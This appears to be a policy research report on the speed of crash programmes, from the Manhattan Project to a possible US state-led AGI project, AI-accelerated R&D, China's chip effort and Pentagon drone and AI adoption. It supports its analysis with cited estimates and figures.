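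Someone who studied only the famous programmes would think that quick success was nearly four times as likely as it is. They would also learn the wrong lessons about method. Suppose that 15 of the 20 quick successes and 45 of the other 80 programmes built their factories before finishing the design. Someone who saw only the successes might conclude that building early was the secret of speed. Yet only 15 of the 60 programmes that built early succeeded quickly, or 25 per cent, compared with 5 of the 40 that waited, or 12.5 per cent. Building early would double the chance of quick success, but three-quarters of the programmes that did it would still not succeed quickly.

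A fairer comparison group would include every programme that met some criterion at its start, such as a minimum budget or the highest national priority, regardless of its outcome. Researchers would record each programme's promised date, the resources it inherited and its actual result. They would count cancelled programmes as failures and keep unfinished ones in the sample, noting how long each has run.

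Ord points out that all five major powers of the Second World War tried to develop an atomic bomb, but only the United States had one by the end. Three of the 17 countries on Hymans's list of dedicated bomb projects succeeded within five years of deciding to build a bomb.

The success rate of crash programmes depends on which ones are counted. Only the United States committed fully to building an atomic bomb during the Second World War, so the success rate is one in five if all attempts count and one in one if only full commitments count. Counting only full commitments would also exclude the Strategic Defense Initiative, because it remained a research programme and no president ordered the full system built. This stricter test makes the programmes more alike but can hide failures, since governments may not fully commit to projects that are going badly. Secrecy hides other failures, and the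 Soviet Union did not openly admit to its Moon landing programme until 1989.

### Racing against a rival who is not racing

Fear of a rival drove many of the fast programmes, but it was not always justified. Some writers argue that the United States rushed to develop both the atomic bomb and long-range missiles when its opponents had chosen not to race.

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. That same month, German leaders decided against a full programme. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no significant progress. Groves, who had taken charge of the American programme in September 1942, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while any real doubt remained. In November Allied investigators examined captured German documents and laboratories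 and found that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon.

The Manhattan Project did not slow down once Germany was no longer a threat. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos at that point. The others tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered. By then, the government's aim was to end the war with Japan.

The missile case is less clear. The missile gap was an illusion, and the Soviet Union decided in about 1958 to build few R-7 intercontinental missiles, just as American fears were rising. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) accepts that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis, but mainly blames the impression made by Soviet missile tests and space flights from the summer of 1957. Yet the race to develop an intercontinental missile was real, since Moscow and Washington had committed to their first ones in the same month of 1954. The United States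 overestimated how many the Soviet Union was deploying. It corrected that mistake in 1961, but still put 1,000 Minuteman missiles into silos over the next few years.

Defenders of the Manhattan Project reply that nobody in Washington could have known of the German decision in 1942, and that letting Hitler get the bomb first would have been far worse than wasting money. This is a good reason for having started the project, but a weaker one for keeping the same pace after 1944. Overestimating a rival is also not harmless insurance, because the rival may respond to the programme that the overestimate prompts. *Watching the Bear* notes that American analysts rarely considered that Soviet programmes might be partly a reaction to American ones.

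A false belief about a rival can speed up a programme as much as a true one, because governments loosen budgets and procedures in response to what they believe. But the belief cannot make an unready technology work. In December 1958 the magazine Aviation Week reported that the Soviet Union was test-flying a nuclear-powered bomber. The story was wrong, but it gave supporters of the American nuclear aircraft programme a strong argument for more money. When Kennedy cancelled the programme more than two years later, its engineers still had no reactor and shield light enough for a useful bomber.

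## How quickly could a state-led programme build more advanced AI?

Fear of a rival has also led to calls for a crash programme in AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, asked it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defines AGI as AI that at least matches people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

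By one estimate, a national project that began in 2025 could have brought forward the growth in AI training by about two years. A project that began today would probably gain less time, because the share of GDP that companies spend on AI is already several times the Manhattan Project's peak.

### Two visions of a national project

The commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue, much as wartime priority ratings did for the atomic bomb. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, although The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence for the proposal "threadbare". The recommendation included no budget or target date.

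Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted such a project five months earlier in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge their work more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the government would probably work with the companies as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and would not have to own them.

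His reasons concerned security and control more than speed. He thought that no start-up could protect its work from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. On that view, a national project could be worthwhile even if it went no faster than the companies.

### When could money finish the job?

More money does not speed up research much if researchers do not yet know which problems to solve. Levin and Maas use "surface area" to mean how easily many people can work on a problem at once. They say that a technology has reached the "runway" when a project the size of the Manhattan Project could finish it within several years. The Pentagon misjudged whether AI had reached that point when it began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. It spent about $100 million a year for a decade pursuing something like AGI, with only a very primitive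 understanding of what that would involve.

Levin and Maas suggest six signs that AI has reached the runway:

- Researchers have divided the problem into known sub-problems.
- They know how much performance improves with more compute, data and time.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent.
- Several approaches exist for getting past each likely obstacle.
- Tests give results quickly.
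- Well-informed companies and governments behave as if more money would work.

The last sign, large-scale funding, is clearly present now, but it was missing in 2020, when no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

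Only some of the work can be checked quickly. A computer can check a program or a proof almost at once, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). There is also no agreed list of the problems that stand between today's models and AGI.

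AI is therefore much closer to the runway than it was in 2020, but a government would no longer be the only one able to attempt a sprint. Levin and Maas assumed that a sprint would need 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, more than any company could afford. In 2020 they estimated that a budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be about $80 billion a year. OpenAI now spends more than half of that on compute alone.

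### Epoch AI's estimate

In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run a national project could carry out by the end of 2027. It assumed the government would pool the private sector's chips and spend as large a share of GDP as major past projects did. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today. Epoch used twice that, $244 billion, which matches NASA's entire share at the height of Apollo.

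Epoch measures chips against the H100, a Nvidia chip from 2022 that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. The first calculation starts from the money:

| Step | Assumption | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | 0.8% of GDP | $244 billion |
| Part spent on hardware | 80% | $195 billion |
| Three years of buying, with chips giving 30% more for the money each year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 | $779 billion at first-year prices |
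| Speed per dollar | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second | 1.7 × 10²² operations a second |
| Length of the training run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Part of full speed achieved | 40% | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Gain from less precise arithmetic | Twice as fast | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The second calculation starts from Nvidia's sales. Epoch projected that the United States would have 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if sales kept growing as before. Running all of them for 100 days under the same assumptions gives

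27 million × 10¹⁵ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Epoch's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is consistent with its assumptions, but the 3 × 10²⁹ it gives at this step is not. The headline figure would be 500 times the compute of the largest training run known in July 2025 and 10,000 times that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2.

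The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate a 500-fold increase takes four and a half years, so the companies would have got there in the second half of 2029, about two years later than a state-led programme could. Epoch attributes one of those two years to pooling the country's compute under one organisation, which would give the largest project four or five times as much, or about a year's growth.

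The other year must come mainly from putting a much larger share of the chips into a single training run, not from buying more chips. Epoch points out that American companies were going to spend roughly $244 billion a year anyway. The estimate does not account for the chips being unavailable to serve customers or run experiments during those 100 days.

The timing is also tight, because a 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to start in September, and chips delivered that autumn would arrive too late. Epoch warns that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, and that a project buying so many chips could push up their price.

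### How much power would it need?

Epoch estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, compared with the 5.7 that New York City uses on average. It thought getting this power would not delay the project for long. The United States already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. The power stations would cost only about $8 billion, so the project could pay a large premium for speed.

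Epoch's estimate of 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. It allows only 0.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, whereas OpenAI had about 1.1 at the end of 2025, with 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch seems to have assumed that chips running at 40 per cent of their full speed also use 40 per cent of their full power, but a chip still draws a good deal of power while waiting for data. If the project's chips were twice as efficient as OpenAI's, 27 million of them would need about 15 gigawatts. The planned gas plants could not supply that much, though spreading the run over several sites would make the power easier to find.

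### What has changed since 2025?

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion that year. That equals about 3 per cent of American GDP, more than seven times the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak, although some of the money is spent outside the United States.

The supply of AI chips has grown quickly too. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which roughly 16 million were probably running. If the total tripled again in 2026, as it did in 2025, about 48 million would be running by the end of the year. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, so it may reach the 27 million in Epoch's estimate a year early and without a national project.

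No single site comes close to holding 27 million H100-equivalents. In May 2026 xAI was aiming to expand Colossus 2, its data centre in Tennessee, to about 1.4 million, according to Epoch AI. It would take about 19 sites of that size to reach the total.

State money would now add much less than it would have a few years ago. The biggest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70 per cent a year. If the whole $1 trillion grows at that rate, private spending will soon rise by as much as a government might add:

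| Extra state spending each year | Share of American GDP | Time for private spending to grow by as much |
|---|---|---|
| $122 billion | 0.4% | 2.6 months |
| $244 billion | 0.8% | 4.9 months |
| $1 trillion | About 3% | 15.7 months |

These figures are too favourable to the state, because they assume that factories could fill its orders on top of everyone else's. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, a sign that they were already scarce. A government that spent another $122 billion might mostly drive up the price. A DX rating would get the project its chips first, leaving fewer for other American buyers, but it would have no legal force over the factories in Taiwan that make most AI chips.

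State money would matter more if private investment faltered. AI spending now takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies, and Epoch sees no guarantee that the spending's rapid growth will continue after 2026. Once the leading developers are using most of the world's AI compute, keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling investment every year. Investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to rise to over $4 trillion in 2029. A government could replace some lost private money, but a project on the scale of Apollo would cover only a small part of that amount.

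Pooling compute would still help. By Epoch's rough estimates, the five developers with the most compute had about 6 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025. That is around three and a half times OpenAI's share, or 11 months of growth at the fourfold annual rate. Taking over every other AI chip in the world would gain about 19 months, but it would also stop all the other work those chips do.

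The advantage of pooling is shrinking, because the leading companies are gathering compute faster than the world is adding it. If OpenAI's compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's total triples, the time gained by taking over the rest of the world's compute falls by about two and a half months a year. Companies also pool chips without state help. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI.

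### Factories, permits and people

A national project that wanted more chips than companies had already ordered would run into serial steps. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long each takes at different scales of investment by one developer:

| What the developer has to do | Investment at which it becomes necessary | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
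| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power station | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Add machines to an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Epoch concluded that growth would slow, delaying a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030, the date implied by the trend, to nearer 2035. OpenAI's growth had not slowed by mid-2026, when its spending was rising faster than Epoch had assumed. But most of that money was still going on chips and data centres, which have the shorter lead times.

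Some of these times are easier to cut than others. xAI built the first part of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is normal. Chip factories are harder to speed up because they depend on machines that ASML, a Dutch company, takes 12 to 18 months to deliver. Engineers then need more time to install the machines and reduce the number of faulty chips.

A government may be able to save the most time on permits, because it controls them. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. A company can do little to avoid that delay except choose another site, but Congress could exempt a national project at no cost to the budget.

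Before a very large training run, developers also need to test their methods on a series of smaller runs, each of which can reveal a problem that changes the next. Epoch thinks this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected. A project that scaled up 500-fold would have to skip many of these trials or wait for them.

Security would add a further step. Aschenbrenner wanted extreme vetting and constant monitoring for the core researchers, who would work in secure rooms and be less free to leave. The research institute RAND has defined five levels of security for AI companies, and in 2024 Belfield wrote that no company yet met the third, which should probably stop criminal gangs but not a leading state. Researchers could keep working while officials vetted them, but their secrets would stay exposed in the meantime. The Manhattan Project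 let British scientists start work quickly, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

### Can AI speed up its own development?

AI models now do part of the research that leads to better models. If they take over enough of it, the number of expert researchers would matter less, and so might the number of chips available for experiments.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In METR's latest tests, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software and have answers that are easy to check.

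AI could also help a laboratory make better use of the chips it already has. If a model designed experiments that gave the same results with half the compute, the laboratory could run twice as many without waiting for a new chip factory.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated from benchmark scores that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI. It adds that METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

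If Anthropic's benchmark scores improved at 1.9 times the old rate, they would be two years ahead of their earlier trend after about two years and three months, in early 2028. Epoch expected a national project to gain about as much by about the same date, but in compute rather than benchmark scores.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

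Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model reported a much larger effect on their own work, saying they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. If that were accurate, and the company's progress only doubled, almost half of the old schedule must have been spent on things that AI did not speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish. Even infinitely productive staff could then only slightly more than double the pace. Informal answers to a poll are too weak to support an exact figure, and the staff may have overestimated their gains. But a gap between a 12-fold gain in productivity and a doubling of progress is what one would expect if steps that must be done in sequence still set much of the pace.

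OpenAI's internal data are less impressive than the benchmark results. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They managed 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of the work of launching them. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures show that real research is far messier than METR's tasks, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening. He is right that a benchmark result of 27 hours does not mean an agent can do 27 hours of ordinary research. But the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March.

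METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or compute would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this. Over a longer period, chips and power would probably matter more. A model that designs better experiments does not speed up the delivery of ASML's chipmaking machines, and the idea that robots could soon build data centres much faster is still speculation.

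### The Genesis Mission

The American government's largest AI project so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. Its main purpose is to use AI in science rather than to build AGI, although officials compared it to the Manhattan Project. Its director, Darío Gil of the Department of Energy, wants to double, within a decade, the productivity of the $1 trillion the country spends on research each year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

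The Genesis Mission chose 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help. Companies around the world invest that much in AI chips and data centres in about three days.

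Congress has not treated the mission as a national priority either. Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work. Gil told FedScoop that funding was limiting the mission. He also denied reports that his office was diverting other research money to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The mission may well be useful to scientists, but it lacks the money and priority of a crash programme.

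### China's chips

China's effort looks more like the crash programmes of the past. American export controls bar Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips and the machines that make them, so the government is paying to develop its own.

China has plenty of electricity, so that is not the main obstacle. But Huawei, the country's leading maker of AI chips, produces far fewer than Nvidia, and its best chips do less computation with the same amount of electricity.

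The hardest part to replace is the machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, which only ASML sells. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret Chinese laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial chips.

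China knows that the machine can work and has hired people who helped to build one, much as the Soviet Union had the American bomb design. But the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build its own plants, and China still needs suppliers for thousands of very precise parts. Obtaining the mirrors and lenses may delay it more than any gap in its technical knowledge.

### Would a government takeover slow the work?

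Taking over the AI companies could easily slow progress at first. Rival teams would have to agree on one set of methods and tools, and some of the best researchers might leave rather than accept government vetting. The companies would also lose customers if the project took their chips, and revenue from customers pays for much of the new compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

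Competition also lets companies try several approaches in parallel, whereas a merged project might settle on one too early. A well-run project can avoid this, as Groves did by keeping rival methods going under a single command. But that meant paying for duplicate work, which a peacetime Congress might regard as waste.

A merger would also let the companies learn from one another. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts to METR's report partly by arguing that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, each leading company probably knows things that would speed up the rest. A national project could share that knowledge among them without waiting for new chips.

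A takeover seems unlikely for now. Two years after the commission recommended the programme, Congress has not created it, and the leading companies still compete with one another. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, but little interest in regulating the industry closely. If the government believes its companies are ahead, it has little reason to take them over.

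Aschenbrenner replies that governments ignore a threat until it frightens them and then act all at once. In March 2020 Congress went within weeks from doing little about Covid-19 to spending more than 10 per cent of GDP. A firm commitment to the atomic bomb also took more than three and a half years. A serious AI attack, or proof that China had stolen a leading model, might change minds as fast as Covid-19 did. However, the Covid-19 money went largely to households and businesses, and distributing money is much quicker than reorganising an industry.

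Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, expand if the pilot succeeded and only later absorb the remaining efforts. He thinks this partnership would be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one country or by large technology companies, but he accepts that such institutions may take years or decades to build.

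Some of the companies would prefer to go more slowly. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in developing the most advanced models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported him, but President Trump did not. If the companies did slow down, a government that wanted to race would have a much stronger reason to run its own project.

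## How quickly can armed forces adopt AI, and could AI speed up weapons development?

A state can gain militarily from better AI by giving it to its soldiers and analysts, or by using it to design weapons faster. Armed forces have been adopting AI for years, so we can compare what was promised with the results. There is much less evidence on whether AI speeds up weapons design.

### American programmes since 2017

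The Pentagon's Maven system, in development since 2017, mainly uses computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) to help analysts find targets. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, had raised it to 5,000.

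In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If these figures are comparable, Maven could process targets about 15 times as fast as the forces could strike them, so something other than analysis probably limited the pace of the bombing. Maven began nine years before the war, but its first users benefited sooner because the system was useful before it included Claude.

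The Pentagon launched its Replicator program in 2023, promising to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small attack drones that cost about $100,000 each, whereas most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. The Pentagon had given the programme no budget of its own, to avoid creating new bureaucracy, so it depended on money from the armed services, which insisted on their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the drones, and separate offices then managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition. Replicator had the deadline of a crash programme, but its leaders lacked the authority that Groves and Schriever had.

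A much larger effort followed in July 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a goal of "domain dominance" in small drones by the end of 2027 (Military Times, *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices*, 2025). The resulting Drone Dominance Program holds contests and orders drones from the companies that do best. It aims to buy more than 200,000 by 2027 (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026).

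The first contest ended in March 2026. Eleven companies had two and a half months to deliver half of their drones and four and a half months to deliver them all. The Pentagon accepted the first batch in June (Edwards, 2026, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*). By 25 August, more than five months after the contest, the companies had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, or 60 per cent (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Harper puts the first order at about 30,000, which may be the number the Pentagon originally planned.

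Roblin thinks the most likely cause was a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from using many of the Chinese components that Ukraine's manufacturers rely on, and other suppliers can't yet make enough motors, batteries and chips. Officials knew about the shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade companies to make more.

The companies delivered about 2,500 drones a month between March and August. They would have to deliver an average of almost 12,000 a month from September 2026 to reach 200,000 by the end of 2027. Deliveries started slowly, so the recent rate was probably higher than 2,500 a month, but the programme still has to speed up a great deal.

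The drones improved quickly. In the first contest, only 24 per cent flew 10 kilometres. In the second, held in late summer 2026, all 11 models tested at long range flew 15 kilometres. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

One attack drone, LUCAS, went from contract to combat in less than a year. A small company, SpektreWorks, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 and copied the design from Iran's Shahed drone. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* reports that American forces in the Middle East received more than 1,300 attack drones and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems in 2026.

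### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial capability (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

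Setting up a headquarters in a year is plausible because it needs little more than people, offices and legal authority. The president can create the command if he notifies Congress, but the Senate must confirm its commander, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command may also need a new law before it can control its own budget and purchases, powers that Replicator lacked. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress looked doubtful in December.

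Opening the command on time would not show that autonomous weapons were ready. The Army wants to field autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats and other systems later, by fiscal year 2028, which ends in September 2028 (Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026)).

### Why software arrives sooner than vehicles

Once the armed forces have a computer system, they can add a new AI model to it without building a factory. Ukraine similarly adds AI to existing drones. One company sells a $300 AI guidance module that manufacturers can fit to them. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that such guidance raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

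Users can delay the adoption of AI software. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Data can also cause delays. Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and maintains the US Air Force's equipment, expects to spend about six months cataloguing its data, staff skills and uses of AI. It will organise, train and equip its staff only after that, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*.

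Software that controls several vehicles at once takes longer to prove. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest for a program that would let one person direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. Companies test their entries with operators in the field, in increasingly difficult rounds, and the contest was still running in November (ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*).

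Building a new vehicle adds years of physical testing. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 to meet an urgent request, and it flew a year later. But the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, no sooner than an ordinary programme might have done, and decided in 2024 to get rid of it.

Buying a drone is also different from adopting AI, because most of the small drones in Ukraine still need a skilled pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. The US Army expected to have enough attack drones for every squad by the end of September 2026, but it had not yet qualified pilots in every squad, according to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones, Still Needs Trained Operators*. The Army's advanced drone course lasts three weeks, but Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective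 in battle.

### Eight barriers to adoption

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wrote his study for the Carnegie Endowment. He used autonomous drones as a test case and drew on his service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, the defence industry and universities. He sorted the obstacles into eight groups and considered which a major war would remove.

| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of a major war |
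|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry enough computing power for complex decisions | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | The Army spent about a decade pairing helicopters with an ageing drone that crews found unhelpful | Resistance fades after early setbacks |
| Bureaucracy | Replicator had to use the services' existing contracts | Procedures speed up |
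| Politics | Congress stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Opposition fades early |
| Industry | Suppliers cannot replace Chinese parts | Output rises, but some parts remain scarce |
| Testing | The Fire Scout spent six years in trials after its first flight | Trials get shorter, but a minimum of safety remains |
| Integration | Units received Replicator's drones without guidance on how to fight with them | The work remains complex |
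| Human oversight | A commander has to approve the use of force | Some steps speed up, but approval remains |

These judgements fit Ukraine's experience fairly well. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it has since cut this to as little as two weeks. Soldiers simply stop using a cheap drone that doesn't work. But even in wartime, the first F-16 fighters reached Ukraine more than a year after the American agreement in May 2023 to send them. Ukrainian pilots then needed several more months before they could fly them consistently.

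The study does not estimate how many months each barrier adds, so it can't show which one matters most. Its interviewees also tend to explain why things went slowly. LUCAS shows that some of these barriers can be low even without a world war, because a cheap copy of a proven weapon needs little new technology and its users already know what it is for.

Steckler wants the Pentagon to keep some barriers, arguing that weak testing may slow adoption because soldiers avoid equipment they don't trust. Replicator's Switchblades reached service fairly quickly, but limited early testing had left the design unprepared for Russian jamming in Ukraine. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by almost 74 per cent.

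### Control over private companies

Most AI expertise belongs to companies, which the Pentagon cannot direct as it would its own laboratories. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a government gets the most from companies' expertise by giving them freedom, but then has less control over what they build and who else can buy it. Tighter control makes the companies less useful. Their study covers American policy on autonomous weapons over four periods.

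| Period | Technological change | Rivalry with China | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Develop expertise jointly with companies |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Leave companies largely free |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | Build expertise inside the Pentagon |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Rely on companies under strict rules |

Each approach disappointed officials and led to another reform. Several autonomous weapons programmes also failed during this period. The Navy, for instance, began developing a combat drone for its aircraft carriers but kept changing the requirements and ended up with a drone that refuels other aircraft.

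Johansen and Kruck studied forms of control and did not measure speed, but their account suggests that reorganisation may not increase speed for long, because staff and suppliers have to learn a new system every few years. The Autonomous Warfare Command is another such reorganisation, and it may not be the last.

Their explanation is less secure than their historical account because it rests on four periods in one country. They also call technological change in the late 2010s moderate, mainly because growth in AI patents had stalled, even though those years produced AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of Go, and the design behind today's language models. The trade-off itself is still easy to see in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of the company's AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

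### The case that AI compresses research

Researchers at the Los Alamos laboratory argue that AI could make existing defence plans obsolete. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, ask how long three advances would have taken at the old rate of progress:

- **Protein structures.** Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, researchers would have matched DeepMind's AlphaFold in the 2070s.
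- **Weather simulation.** An AI model called FourCastNet ran 45,000 times as fast as traditional methods. That equals about 15.5 doublings, so if computers double in speed every 18 months, faster hardware alone would have taken 23 years to match it.
- **New materials.** AI identified almost 400,000 stable compounds. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year, a rate at which the same number would take 160 years.

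The examples show that AI can cut decades from the time needed to solve a well-defined computing problem, but they are weaker evidence that it can speed up the development of a whole weapon. FourCastNet was trained on a huge record of past weather, whereas the designers of a new missile may have data from only a few test flights. The new materials are predictions, and someone still has to make each useful one in quantity.

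Generous and colleagues also argue that AI lowers the cost of trying ideas. Six mathematicians might spend a year and about $1 million developing one promising new way to break a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand algorithms for a few hundred dollars, or less than a dollar each. At that price, an AI attempt would be worth making even if it were a million times less likely to succeed. This is a much cheaper way of pursuing many approaches in parallel, but it has the same weakness, because a thousand attempts by one model may all miss the same idea.

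The argument also requires an easy way to check each answer. Code-breaking has one, but new engines and armour have to be built and physically tested.

### Turning an AI lead into weapons

There seems to be no published estimate of how fast a state with a large lead in AI could turn it into new weapons. The closest is a scenario in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI. In this scenario, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, so the decade to 2040 would bring as much progress as a century at the old rate.

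Such progress could threaten submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which survive by being hard to find. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines and keep them in service until late this century. In the scenario, before the last of them went on its first patrol, sensing technology would already be 50 years beyond what the Navy could have expected at the end of their service.

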